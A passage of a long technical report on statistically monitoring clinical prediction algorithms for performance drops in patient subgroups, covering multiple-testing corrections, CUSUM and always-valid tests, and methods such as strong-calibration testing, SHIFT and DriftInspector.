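The limits in the last column of the table are set by simulating histories without degradation, as for the readmission charts. Bonferroni allows for the worst case, in which no two false alarms coincide. Groups that share patients tend to give false alarms together, so the chance of at least one false alarm is smaller than the sum of the groups' separate chances. The simulated limit accounts for this because it depends only on the largest result in each history.

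In the group chart of Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, the sum for all patients is the total of the other two sums. For a single test of those three groups, a Bonferroni correction, which doesn't account for this overlap, would set the limit at 2.13 standard deviations, and a simulation would set it at about 2.03. Compared with testing one group, the Bonferroni limit requires 43% more patients and the simulated limit 33% more.

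Finding the level that 5% of simulated histories exceed takes only a few thousand simulations, while checking a separate limit of 0.005% for each of 1,000 groups would take hundreds of thousands.

A strict fixed cut-off can replace a formal correction for multiple tests. Giobergia and de Alfaro tested 192,099 groups in their census data and declared drift if any group's test statistic exceeded 5. Their cut-off was slightly looser than a Bonferroni correction, which would set the limit at about 5.15 for that many two-sided tests under a normal distribution. They still saw false alarms in only 1.6% of the runs without drift, probably in large part because the groups overlapped so heavily. They missed 14.6% of the real drifts.

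The cut-off of 5 was also close to the value that worked best on the same benchmark, so the false-alarm rate could differ on other data. In the running example, a cut-off of 5 would require 435 dialysis patients, or 4,350 patients in all, which is still little more than half of what overall monitoring needs.

### Where the advantage ends

The advantage of named groups shrinks as the affected share grows, so a correction for watching many groups can more easily cancel it. The next table again uses a ten-point rise, for a list in which one group matches the affected group exactly.

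| Share of patients affected | Patients needed, overall monitoring | Patients needed, affected group tested alone | Groups that use up the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,900 | 790 | about 45 billion |
| 20% | 1,970 | 390 | about 42,000 |
| 30% | 880 | 260 | about 460 |
| 40% | 490 | 200 | about 50 |
| 50% | 320 | 160 | about 13 |

The last column does not depend on the size of the fall, because the size affects both kinds of monitoring equally. A hospital worried about faults that affect half its patients, such as those from a bad software update, gains little from a list of more than a dozen groups.

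These figures assume a single look at the data and a group that exactly matches the affected patients. An imperfect match sharply reduces the break-even number of groups. In the dialysis example, monitoring the kidney clinic's patients had an efficiency of 0.25, compared with 0.10 for overall monitoring. This 2.5-fold advantage is the same as that of an exact match when 40% of patients are affected, so monitoring about 50 groups cancels it. For the chronic illness group, which had an efficiency of 0.20, monitoring 13 groups is enough to cancel the advantage.

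A longer list can still speed up detection if it includes a group that matches the affected patients more closely. With ten groups, of which the kidney clinic is the best match, detection takes about 60 weeks. With 1,000 groups that include the dialysis patients, it takes 29 weeks. Adding 990 groups that match no better than the kidney clinic would make detection slower.

Repeated testing raises the break-even number of groups, because it raises the limit for overall monitoring too, and extra groups raise a limit less when it is already high. If the hospital tests all its accumulated data at the end of each month for a year and divides the 5% by twelve, the break-even number rises from 50 groups to about 2,600 when 40% of patients are affected, and from 13 to about 180 when half are.

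### Repetition over time

A hospital that tests twenty separate groups every month at the 5% significance level runs 240 tests a year and can expect twelve false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) measured this effect for tools that compare incoming data with older data, by running each one on 30 successive days. It reports that one common measure, the population stability index, raised an alarm nearly every day when it had fewer than 200 records a day. A Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms from the statistical tests but also made those tests less sensitive.

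CUSUM charts have a similar problem. The chart for readmissions among unflagged patients, with a limit of 12, gave a false alarm about every thirty years. If a hospital runs twenty such charts on separate wards, the average time to the first false alarm is about a twentieth of that, or 18 months. With 100 charts, it is under four months.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the theory of detecting changes in many data streams at once. For a well-designed chart, the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. That makes it affordable to restore the thirty-year interval:

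| Wards with a chart | Limit for each chart | Unflagged patients on the affected ward before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | about 500 |
| 20 | 18 | about 820 |
| 100 | 22 | about 980 |

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes a monitor for language models that runs ten one-sided CUSUM tests and stops at the first alarm. To keep the total false-alarm probability at $\alpha$ over a fixed period, each test is allowed a false-alarm probability of $\alpha/10$. Setting alarm limits that meet this condition requires enough data, and the paper reports that its own data were too limited.

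In a check on synthetic data, the researchers set alarm limits for twelve independent measures just high enough to give no false alarms on two calibration series. On new data in which nothing had changed, the false-alarm rate for each measure ranged from 4% to 58%, and the chance of a false alarm on at least one of the twelve was 98.5%. A hospital that uses a few months of records to set a separate limit for each small group could also set its limits too low.

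### Spending an error budget

A hospital can also fix the total probability of a false alarm over a period and decide how much of it to use at each look. Statisticians call this alpha spending. An even split, as in the readmission study, is only one choice. With 5% for a year of monthly tests, it gives each month 0.42% and a limit of 2.64 standard deviations. If the hospital expects trouble soon after launch, it can spend half the budget in the first three months. The limit is then 2.39 in those months and 2.77 in the other nine, so early faults are easier to detect and later ones harder. (It can divide the budget unequally among groups in the same way.)

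The false-alarm budget applies only to the period it was set for. A hospital that starts a new 5% budget every year has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in five years.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

With an always-valid test, a hospital does not have to decide in advance how often to look. In the readmission example, one such test starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 for every unflagged patient who returns and by 0.957 for every one who does not. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome at a 12% readmission rate divided by its probability at 8%. As long as the true rate is 8%, the number does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often and for however long the hospital checks it.

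If the rate is 12% from the start, the number reaches the limit of 20 after about 310 patients. To correct for watching 20 groups, the hospital raises the limit to 400, which takes about 630 patients to reach. For 100 groups, it raises the limit to 2,000, which takes about 800.

The test works less well when the degradation comes late. After 500 patients at the normal rate, the number has typically fallen to about 0.015, and it takes about 440 more patients to climb back to 1. A CUSUM chart avoids this by restarting whenever its evidence falls to a floor, but the repeated restarts mean it will eventually give a false alarm. Halme and Koivunen describe methods that control the false discovery rate over unlimited time by raising the limits as time passes. These methods can also take a long time to detect a late change, a serious drawback for an algorithm that may work well for years before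 something changes.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applies sequential testing to models that keep adapting to new data. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the model's current error exceeds an upper bound on its original error plus a tolerance. It limits the chance of a false alarm even when no outcomes are available, and the paper also looks for tighter bounds that would raise genuine alarms sooner.

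### The first alarm

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that controlling the average wait before a false alarm conflicts with controlling the false discovery rate. If nothing ever changes, a monitor that gives a false alarm after 10,000 observations on average will certainly give one eventually. A hospital that waits for the first alarm and then reports it is reporting a false one, so the false discovery rate at that moment is 100%, however long the average wait.

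They measure the error relative to the expected length of monitoring. A hospital that wants an error of at most 5% within 400 observations sets the level at 0.05/400, or 0.000125, and may then stop and report at any time within that period. They tested this on 100 simulated streams in which some averages rose by half a standard deviation after observation 100. The charts are related to CUSUM, but they add up the evidence for every possible start date, while CUSUM keeps only the strongest.

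| Method | Chance of a false alarm within 400 observations if nothing changes | Delay in finding 80% of 10 changed streams | Delay in finding 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected for time only | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Corrected for time and streams, Bonferroni type | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Corrected for time and streams, Benjamini–Hochberg type | 3% | 85 | 77 |

With ten changed streams, the Bonferroni-type correction lengthens the delay by about 70% and the Benjamini–Hochberg type by about 40%. With 50 changed streams, the Benjamini–Hochberg type adds only 13%, because each detected change loosens the limit for the other streams. The delays would be about three times as long in the dialysis example, where the error rate rises by only 0.28 standard deviations per patient.

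In another experiment, Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran an older method that keeps the false discovery rate at 5% at any fixed time. When nothing changed and they stopped at the first alarm, it gave a false alarm in 91% of the runs. Such a method does not protect a hospital that checks its charts continuously and acts on the first alarm.

Their method has to identify which streams changed. They found that methods that only detect that some stream has changed usually raise an alarm sooner, because they can pool weak evidence from several streams.

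### Thousands of hospital indicators in England

The English health regulator, the Care Quality Commission, faced multiplicity on a much larger scale before hospitals began to monitor algorithms. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the regulator watched thousands of indicators of hospital performance while controlling the false discovery rate. The system converted each indicator to a Z-score, its distance from the expected value in standard deviations, and used sequential tests that adjusted for how ill the patients were.

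The false discovery rate suits a regulator because some of its many indicators are always likely to reflect real problems, and its staff can follow up a batch of alerts as long as most are genuine. A single hospital with one algorithm and ten groups more often has no degradation to detect, in which case any alarm is false.

The Z-scores also had to allow for overdispersion, meaning that hospitals differ by more than chance would produce even when none of them has a problem. Without that allowance, a correction for the number of groups can fail completely. If the true standard deviation is twice what the formula assumes, the Bonferroni limit for 100 groups, 3.29 standard deviations, is really only 1.64. Each group then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, as it would with no correction. The same could happen to a hospital's charts if error rates vary from month to month for harmless reasons,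 such as changes in staffing.

A separate English system has sent out monthly mortality alerts since 2007. At each hospital trust, it keeps a chart for each of 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures, with the alert limit set so that each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. That works out to about one false alarm every eight years at a single trust and about twelve a year across 100 trusts.

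Indicators can measure the wrong thing even when false alarms are controlled. The regulator later combined many of them into a risk score for planning inspections. Only six of the 13 trusts that inspectors later rated inadequate had been in the highest-risk band.

### Alarm limits that did not carry over

KAISEN, the audit procedure that Roy and colleagues tested on synthetic patients, includes a CUSUM chart that tracks the gap in error rates between patients on Medicaid or without insurance and those with commercial insurance. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients, with the first eight windows as the baseline, and the gap widened at window 20. The researchers simulated 16 diseases in three cohorts, for 48 runs, and tried three alarm limits.

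| Limit (multiple of the baseline standard deviation) | Changes detected, of 48 | Average delay when detected (windows) | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | Windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 | 5 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 | 3 | 52 |

Taken together, the runs show the usual trade-off between false alarms and detection. But at the middle limit, one cohort had all 27 false alarms and no missed changes, while another had seven of the eight missed changes.

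The short baseline is a likely cause. An average over eight windows with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.018, so the average will be at least 0.03 too low about one time in 20. The chart would then add about 0.025 in every window even though nothing had changed, and would reach the typical limit of 0.31 in about twelve windows. The estimated standard deviation is also uncertain by roughly a quarter. In the cohort that had most of the missed changes, a noisy baseline led to a higher limit.

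The evidence is limited to three cohorts, and the 27 false alarms occurred in five runs, so they are closer to five independent events than to 27. Roy and colleagues recommend no default limit. They advise hospitals to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, calibrate the limit on their own patients, and recalibrate when the patient population changes.

A separate one-time audit of 15 patient characteristics across the 16 diseases also used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The gap for age was 11 points, but it was not statistically significant for any disease. Some age groups had so few patients with the outcome that, even before the correction, the smallest age gap the audit could reliably detect was 33 points.

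### What false alarms cost staff

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues expect a quality assurance team to investigate the cause of each alarm and decide whether to change the algorithm or the data feeding it. If that takes 20 hours of staff time, running 20 uncorrected tests every month would produce an average of one false alarm a month and use 240 staff hours a year.

The team would also learn to distrust the alarms. If the algorithm's performance declines for some group once every two years, about 4% of the alarms would be genuine. A correction that keeps the false-alarm probability at 5% a year and still detects 80% of real declines would raise that share to about 89%.

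Roy and colleagues describe the same danger for sepsis alerts at the bedside, where too many false alarms can lead clinicians to ignore or override genuine ones, a problem they call alert fatigue. A monitoring team has more time than a nurse responding to a sepsis alert, but it also has to decide which alarms to investigate first.

Avoiding false alarms altogether can be just as harmful, because it delays warnings of real changes. In a smaller test with two diseases, Roy and colleagues eliminated false alarms by raising the limit from four to eight standard deviations. The average delay among the changes they detected rose from 1.25 to 5.25 windows, so the algorithm scored about 6,300 patients between a change and the warning, compared with 1,500 at the lower limit.

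## Can a test find out whether any group is affected, without naming it?

A hospital can only list groups that somebody has thought of, and every group it adds raises the threshold for an alarm. An existence test needs no list because a program searches the records for patients who seem to do worse than they should, and one statistical test covers everything the program proposes. The result is only whether there is evidence that some sufficiently large group is doing badly.

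### Why yes or no takes less data

Suppose the program proposes the kidney clinic's patients, half of whom are on dialysis, as the affected group, and the medical algorithm's error rate for them has risen from 15% to 20%. If the rise is too large to be chance, the algorithm has become less accurate for some group, even though "kidney clinic" describes the affected patients poorly. Detecting the rise takes about 3,200 patients.

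To name the right group, the hospital would also have to show that the clinic's dialysis patients account for the whole rise. Comparing them with the clinic's other patients takes about 3,900 patients at 80% power. Even with that many patients, someone must already know to divide the clinic by dialysis rather than by age, ward or medication.

Such a test can provide evidence that the algorithm fails some group, but a negative result does not show that it works for everyone. In a detailed record, most kinds of patient occur only once, and nobody can check a predicted risk of 20% against one patient who either returned or did not. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, cite a proof that no useful procedure can guarantee prediction ranges that are right equally often for every kind of patient. Their own test assumes the algorithm is reliable unless the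 data show otherwise.

### What counts as a group

If any set of patients can count as a group, every algorithm that makes errors will fail the test, because the patients it got wrong form a group with a 100% error rate. Requiring that groups be defined by items in the patient record hardly helps, because 20 yes-or-no items give more than a million combinations, enough to describe almost any set of patients exactly.

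Setting a minimum group size helps more, but some groups will still look bad by chance. If an algorithm has a true error rate of 15% in each of 1,000 separate groups of 20 patients, there is a 73% chance that at least one group will have nine or more errors, an observed error rate of at least 45%. With 200 patients in each group, the worst group typically has an observed error rate of about 23%.

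An existence test therefore evaluates a proposed group on patients whose data were not used to propose it. If the program proposes several groups, the test also corrects for their number. The hospital has to set the minimum group size and the tolerance beforehand, because they define a failure, and anyone who chose them afterwards could pick values that gave the answer they wanted. Singh and colleagues advise a minimum size that leaves at least 100 patients in the smallest group, which is 5% of a dataset of 2,000.

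In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) applied the calibration test of Feng and colleagues to three models that estimate melanoma risk from images of skin lesions. The models were the winner of a 2020 competition and two of its component models. Each was tested separately for over-estimated and under-estimated risk on two collections, of 10,982 and 603 images. With the tolerance set to zero, all 12 tests detected miscalibration, each with a reported p-value of 0.0.

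A hospital learns very little from that, because no real algorithm is exactly right for every kind of patient. If an algorithm overestimated everyone's risk by one percentage point, hardly any doctor would treat a patient differently. But at a true risk near 20%, a simple test without a tolerance would have an 80% chance of detecting that error after about 10,000 patients.

### Earlier attempts to audit every group

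Computer scientists came to this problem through research on fairness. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) described a classifier that accepts Black men and White women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, it accepts men and women at the same rate, and Black and White people at the same rate, so an audit of race alone or sex alone finds no difference. They showed that checking a very large collection of groups is, in the worst case, as hard computationally as a learning problem with no known efficient solution. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms can often do the checking, and today's existence tests use them to search for affected groups.

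Another line of work from the same year tried to repair algorithms as well as audit them. It introduced multicalibration, which *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) defines as calibration on a collection of identifiable, possibly overlapping groups at once. The blog post *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024) describes it as stronger than overall calibration but weaker than calibration for every combination of patient characteristics, which is often impossible. Feng and colleagues say that such methods typically need at least tens of thousands of patients, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. They settled for a yes-or-no test because it can work with a few thousand.

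### The strong-calibration test, step by step

An algorithm is strongly calibrated if its predicted risk is right for every kind of patient. With $\hat p(X)$ as the predicted risk for a patient with record $X$ and $p_0(X)$ as the true risk, the test looks for evidence that

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p(X) - p_0(X)| > \delta\big) > \epsilon.$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerance and $\epsilon$ the minimum group size. The version for under-estimated risk is the easiest to follow:

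1. Split the patients whose outcomes are known into two parts. Half and half is the simplest choice, but the method does not require it.
2. On the first part, train several models to predict the residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted risk. A positive predicted residual means that similar patients had the outcome more often than the algorithm predicted.
3. Use each model to rank the patients in the second part, from the largest predicted residual down to zero.
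4. Go down each ranking and keep a running sum. Each patient adds $(Y - \hat p - \delta)\times \hat g$, where $Y$ is the outcome and $\hat g$ the predicted residual. The test statistic is the highest point that any model's sum reaches.
5. Simulate new outcomes for the second part as if every patient's true risk were exactly $\hat p + \delta$, and find the highest point again. After thousands of repetitions, the limit is the value that only 5% of simulations exceed.

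The table works through step 4 for six invented patients and a tolerance of five points.

| Rank | Predicted risk | Predicted residual | Outcome | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.30 | returned | +0.225 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.25 | stayed home | −0.088 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.20 | returned | +0.160 | 0.298 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.15 | returned | +0.105 | 0.403 (peak) |
| 5 | 35% | 0.10 | stayed home | −0.040 | 0.363 |
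| 6 | 10% | 0.05 | stayed home | −0.008 | 0.355 |

The first patient adds (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) × 0.30, or 0.225. If every patient's true risk were five points above the prediction, the sum would reach 0.403 about 5.7% of the time. This is just above the 5% threshold, so the test does not reject.

The running sum is a CUSUM that takes patients in order of their predicted residuals instead of the order in which they went home. An early peak points to a small group, and a steep climb points to a large error. If 10% of patients have under-estimated risks and the ranking puts them first, the sum peaks after the first tenth of patients, before the other 90% can dilute it. To set a minimum group size, the hospital ignores any peak that comes before that share of patients. Without a minimum, the test is still valid, but it counts groups of any size.

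Two older kinds of test also train a model to predict residuals. One averages over all patients with a positive predicted residual, which dilutes the effect in a small group. The other sorts patients into bins and may split the group between two of them.

### What the theorems guarantee

Feng and colleagues prove that with a single split the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% at any sample size, even if the residual models are useless. This holds because the test patients had no influence on the models, and the simulation uses the least favourable case in which the algorithm is still within its tolerance. A bad model does, however, reduce the test's power.

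Their second theorem concerns power. Let $\Psi$ be the average score that a perfect residual model would produce, $n_1$ the number of patients used for training, $n_2$ the number used for testing, and $|\Lambda|$ the number of candidate models. The theorem applies once

$$\Psi - c_1 n_1^{-\omega/2} \;\ge\; c_2\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(|\Lambda|(n_2+1)/\alpha\big)}{n_2}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted Type I error, $\omega$ describes how fast the models learn, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The left side is the signal that remains after subtracting the models' imperfections, and the right side is the noise. Beyond this point, the chance of missing the group shrinks exponentially as $n_2$ grows, provided that at least one candidate has learned the residuals well.

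The number of models appears only inside the logarithm. With 1,000 test patients and $\alpha$ = 5%, going from one model to ten raises the log term from 9.9 to 12.2, so the same signal requires roughly 23% more test patients. Using a hundred models requires about 47% more. Having more models gives the hospital a better chance that one of them suits the fault. Going from one model to ten brings a smaller increase than going from one named group to ten, which nearly doubled the number of dialysis patients needed, but only because the bound already corrects for every possible stopping point along the ranking.

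The theorem also implies that a hospital should train on just enough patients and keep the rest for testing, but it does not say how many that is because the constants are unknown. Cross-validation avoids this choice. With four folds, models trained on three quarters of the patients rank the remaining quarter, and this repeats until every patient has been tested. The false-alarm guarantee then holds only approximately, for large samples, and requires the residual models to stabilize as data accumulate. In a simulation with a target of 10%, false alarms stayed under control even with 100 patients. However, the simulation used only 100 datasets per setting, so its standard error was about three percentage points and it would have missed a small excess.

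### A simulation and two hospital audits

The main simulation used ten patient characteristics and a different risk formula for a subgroup of 9% of patients. The researchers audited a logistic regression, which could not represent the subgroup's formula, and a random forest, which could represent it but learned it slowly. Their test had the highest power in every setting, while tests that ranked patients only by predicted risk, as standard calibration checks do, had the lowest. In some settings, tests that accumulated scores detected the problem twice as often as tests that sorted patients into bins.

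The best residual model depended on the algorithm under audit. Random forests usually gave the strongest evidence against the logistic regression. Kernel logistic regression did better against the random forest, because another forest could detect few of the first one's errors. This is a good reason to try several kinds of residual model.

However, the simulation did not cover very small groups. At tolerances of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 points, the poorly calibrated patients made up 60%, 50% and 30% of all patients for the logistic regression, and 80%, 50% and 30% for the random forest. A group the size of the dialysis patients would be much harder to find.

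The method's best-known hospital result comes from an early version of the paper, the preprint *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023). Feng, Gossmann and colleagues trained a random forest on 250,000 patients of Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital to predict death within a year. They then audited it on samples of 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 other patients, repeating the exercise 40 times, with a tolerance of 2.5 points. The share of audits that detected under-estimated risk reached 100%. This was more than five times the rate of the other methods according to the text, but only more than double according to the abstract. The patients with under-estimated risks were under 60 and had predicted risks above 40%. Doctors would already regard those patients as very ill, so the error may matter less than a similar one near a treatment threshold.

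The published version replaces this audit with one of a readmission model from the same hospital. That model was trained on 22,000 patients, the audits covered 2,000 to 8,000, and the tolerance was five points. The test detected over-estimated risk. The running sum rose briefly and then fell, which suggests that the affected group was small. The evidence for under-estimation was only moderate. The published paper supports the method's usefulness on hospital records, but the mortality figures come only from the preprint.

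In both audits, the researchers drew the training and audit patients at random from the same records, so the gaps they found were present from the start and do not show degradation. The test compares predictions with outcomes at one time, so a hospital would have to run it when it accepted the algorithm and again later to detect a fall in performance. After deployment, follow-up care that prevents patients from returning would also make the risks of flagged patients look overestimated.

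### SHIFT, a comparison of two datasets

SHIFT, the method Singh and colleagues used on the two hospitals' readmission data, compares an old and a new dataset to test directly whether the algorithm's performance has fallen by more than the tolerance in any group above the minimum size. It runs separate tests for covariate shift (a change in the mix of patients) and concept drift (a change in the meaning of their records).

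Suppose half of a group's patients have records on which the algorithm errs 10% of the time, and the other half have records on which it errs 30% of the time. The group's error rate is 20%. If patients with the second kind of record grow to three quarters of the group, the rate rises to 25% because of the mix alone. If the error rate for those patients then rises to 40%, the group's rate reaches 32.5%. The extra 7.5 points come from a change in how records relate to outcomes.

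SHIFT uses part of both datasets to model how often the algorithm errs for each kind of patient, before and after. To look for a change in meaning, it takes as its candidate group the patients whose modelled error rate has risen by more than the tolerance. It then uses the rest of the data to test whether that group's error rate has risen. The test corrects for mistakes in the models. In a simulation where only the patient mix had changed, a version without this correction wrongly reported a change in meaning as well.

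The researchers measured power on simulated patients with ten characteristics. The change affected about 7.8% of these patients. The comparison methods were two general tests for differences between datasets, the kernel conditional independence test (KCI) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Every test used a 5% significance level.

| What changed in the group | SHIFT | KCI | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
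| What the records imply | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| The mix of patients | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

Each dataset had 2,000 patients. The main text gives 8,000, but according to the appendix, the researchers reduced the number here because the kernel tests were slow. In the first row, overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. If accuracy was around 84%, as in another of their simulations, a plain comparison of overall accuracy would have detected that drop about one time in nine. SHIFT's detection rate of 0.56 is therefore a large improvement, although it still missed the problem in almost half of the runs. The kernel tests also had a harder task, because they test for any difference, while SHIFT tests only for lost performance.

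In the second row, SHIFT rejected the null hypothesis in 94% of runs, although it recovered the true group with an accuracy of only 41.9%, against 73.7% in the first row. A test can therefore detect a problem even when it identifies the affected group poorly.

If the first test rejects, SHIFT checks whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the fall. The null hypothesis in this second stage is that the variable does explain the fall. SHIFT therefore keeps a variable as a possible explanation when the test fails to reject, and with little data it keeps nearly every variable.

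In the readmission case, all the patients had heart failure. Within 30 days, 12.4% of them returned at the academic hospital and 18.5% at the safety-net hospital. The researchers set a tolerance of two points and a minimum group size of 5%. The test for patient mix identified the group whose accuracy fell by 15.4%, against 6.1% overall. The test for a change in meaning was also significant, and the number of earlier emergency visits was the leading suspected cause in both. A variable flagged by both tests may have changed its definition, and this possibility led the researchers to the faulty extraction. They report that correcting it removed the significant result for patient mix but not for the change in meaning, so the extraction may be only part of the explanation.

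The second case study used census data and an algorithm that predicts who has public health insurance. The algorithm was trained in Nebraska, and its accuracy fell by 13.7% in Louisiana. SHIFT found a group, making up 50.6% of the Louisiana sample, whose accuracy fell by 19.4%, which implies a fall of about 8% among everyone else. Correcting the algorithm for that group alone raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, and retraining it for everyone raised it to 0.730. The confidence intervals for the two results overlap, so the evidence that correcting for the group alone is better overall is weak.

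In both case studies, the fall in overall accuracy was already obvious. With more than 6,000 patients from each hospital, the standard error of the readmission comparison was below one point. The case studies therefore show that SHIFT can help explain a known fall, but the evidence that it can find a fall in a subgroup while overall accuracy holds steady comes from the simulation.

### Testing where the correct predictions fall

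Dolin and colleagues proposed a simpler comparison in 2025. For each patient, the hospital records whether the prediction was correct ($Z = 1$) or wrong ($Z = 0$) and attaches this to the patient's characteristics. It then tests whether the combined data have the same distribution before and after deployment:

$$H_0:\; p_{t_0}(s, c, z) = p_{t_1}(s, c, z),$$

where $s$ stands for the algorithm's inputs and $c$ for other clinical and demographic variables. If errors move from the general wards to the dialysis unit, the overall error rate can stay at 15% while the combined distribution changes.

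Any general test for a difference between two datasets could detect that some group is affected without naming it. The Friedman–Rafsky test, for example, links all the patients into a tree in which neighbours are as similar as possible, and counts the links that join a patient in the old dataset to one in the new. If there are few such links, the two datasets differ.

However, the test can reject for many reasons other than degradation. A new surgical ward changes the distribution of $s$ and $c$, so the test can reject even if the algorithm is as accurate as before for every kind of patient. The test can also reject because predictions have improved. It has no tolerance for small changes and no minimum group size, so with enough patients it would raise an alarm for almost any change in a hospital's intake.

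With few patients, the test may miss real differences. The MMD test in the first row of the SHIFT comparison was in effect this proposal, because the researchers applied it to patients' characteristics together with whether each prediction was wrong. It rejected the null hypothesis in 6% of runs, hardly more than the 5% expected from false alarms. That is one simulation of one general test, and another test might do better. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that power falls as the number of variables grows. They suggest first collecting outcomes for the patients whose outcomes would be most informative, which could help where outcomes are expensive to collect.

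### The price of splitting the data

Patients who help to propose a group cannot also serve as fresh evidence about it. In the dialysis example, with 100 outcomes a week and half the patients set aside to propose the group, the numbers look like this:

| How the hospital tests | Efficiency of the group | Patients needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| It names the dialysis patients in advance | 1 | 790 | 8 |
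| A program proposes exactly the dialysis patients | 1 | 1,580 | 16 |
| A program proposes a moderately good match | 0.5 | 3,160 | 32 |
| A program proposes a poor match | 0.2 | 7,900 | 79 |
| It monitors all patients, without splitting | 0.1 | 7,900 | 79 |

With an even split, the search helps only if the proposed group is more than twice as efficient as the group of all patients. The actual requirement is a little stricter, because the table leaves out the higher limit for trying several candidates.

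The second row also makes the search look easier than it is. Half of the 1,580 patients is 790, of whom 79 are on dialysis. Those 79 would have about 20 wrong predictions instead of the expected 12, out of about 126 wrong predictions in all. Eight extra errors are weak evidence, and a program that searches thousands of possible groups would often pick a different one. With small samples, the difficulty of finding the group is probably a bigger problem than the loss of test patients.

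Cross-validation recovers most of the patients that a single split makes unavailable for testing, but it does not make the group easier to find. It also makes the result depend less on the luck of one random split, since the test can reject on one division of the data and not on another. A hospital that kept redrawing the split until the test rejected would lose its protection against false alarms.

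### From batches to continuous monitoring

The strong-calibration test, SHIFT and the prediction-correctness test all compare complete batches. At 100 discharges a week, an audit of 4,000 patients covers 40 weeks, and one of 8,000 covers 80. If the outcome is death within a year, the last patient's result arrives a year later. A fault that begins halfway through a batch raises the group's average error rate by half as much as one present from the start, so the batch would need four times as many patients to detect it.

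Testing smaller batches brings back the problem of repeated tests. If the hospital ran four audits a year and divided a 5% chance of a false alarm among them, each audit would cover 1,300 patients and need stronger evidence to raise an alarm than Feng and colleagues required in their tests on 2,000 or more.

E-values let a hospital carry evidence from one batch to the next. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against it. The always-valid readmission test, which multiplied its total by 1.5 for each return, is built from e-values. *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test* (Henzi, Puke, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2023) uses them to replace a standard calibration check that sorts patients by predicted risk. A hospital can multiply the e-values from successive batches and raise an alarm when the product reaches 20. Quarterly e-values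 of 3, 2.5 and 3 would raise the alarm because their product is 22.5, though none of them is convincing alone.

Sorting by predicted risk would miss many hidden groups, as the strong-calibration simulation showed. A hospital could instead train residual models on all earlier quarters, use them to rank the new quarter's patients, and turn the result into an e-value. Every quarter's outcomes would then be used first for testing and later for training. The first quarters would contribute little evidence, because the models would have little training data. If a new fault appeared, the models would also need at least one quarter of bad outcomes before they could rank the right patients first.

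Dolin and colleagues discuss two established methods that update with every patient, but prefer batch tests to both. Bayesian change-point detection keeps a running probability that something has changed. It can identify when the change happened but not which patients it affected. It also needs reliable prior estimates of how often changes occur, which hospitals rarely have. Methods from conformal prediction accumulate evidence that new patients no longer resemble earlier ones, but they also don't show which patients are affected. They assume that the order of patients carries no information, which is false when an infection spreads through a ward or treatment habits change.

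## Can a search say which patients are affected, and can its answer be trusted?

An existence test can show that an algorithm is failing some group, but the hospital can't warn clinicians or repair a data feed until it knows which patients belong to that group. Several methods propose such a group. They are fairly good at finding where errors are common, but less reliable at estimating the error rate and the group's boundaries.

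### Listing every combination

DriftInspector, the method Giobergia and colleagues tested on census records, starts from attributes such as age band, sex and type of employer. It works in four steps:

1. In the training data, a program lists every combination of attribute values that covers at least a set share of people, which was 1% in the experiments. If women under 36 make up less than 1%, no narrower group of women under 36 can qualify, so the program skips them all.
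2. For each group, it measures accuracy in a reference window, when all was well, and in the current window.
3. It divides the difference by its uncertainty, $t = |\mu_R - \mu_C| / \sqrt{\nu_R + \nu_C}$, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the estimated accuracy and its variance in each window.
4. It raises an alarm if any group's $t$ exceeds 5, and ranks the groups by $t$.

A cut-off of 5 is hard to reach in small groups. Suppose each window contains 80 dialysis patients, with 12 wrong predictions in the first and 20 in the second. Then $t$ is only about 1.6. The second window would need 40 wrong predictions, an error rate of 50%, to reach the cut-off.

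The faults in the experiments were often that severe, because the researchers created them by reversing people's true outcomes or blurring images. On the census data, the method missed 14.6% of the faults, while a detector that tracked only the overall error rate missed 25.3% with nearly the same false-alarm rate. When the fault covered more than about a tenth of the people, nearly every method found it.

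The ranking was good but imprecise. In one test, the researchers blurred photographs of young people with wavy hair, lipstick and big lips, who made up 7.5% of a collection of celebrity faces. The software's accuracy for them fell by 62 points. The blurred group ranked 17th, and many of the groups above it were its subsets, such as those who also had an oval face and heavy makeup. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, the blurred group ranked second, behind one that had heavy makeup in place of lipstick.

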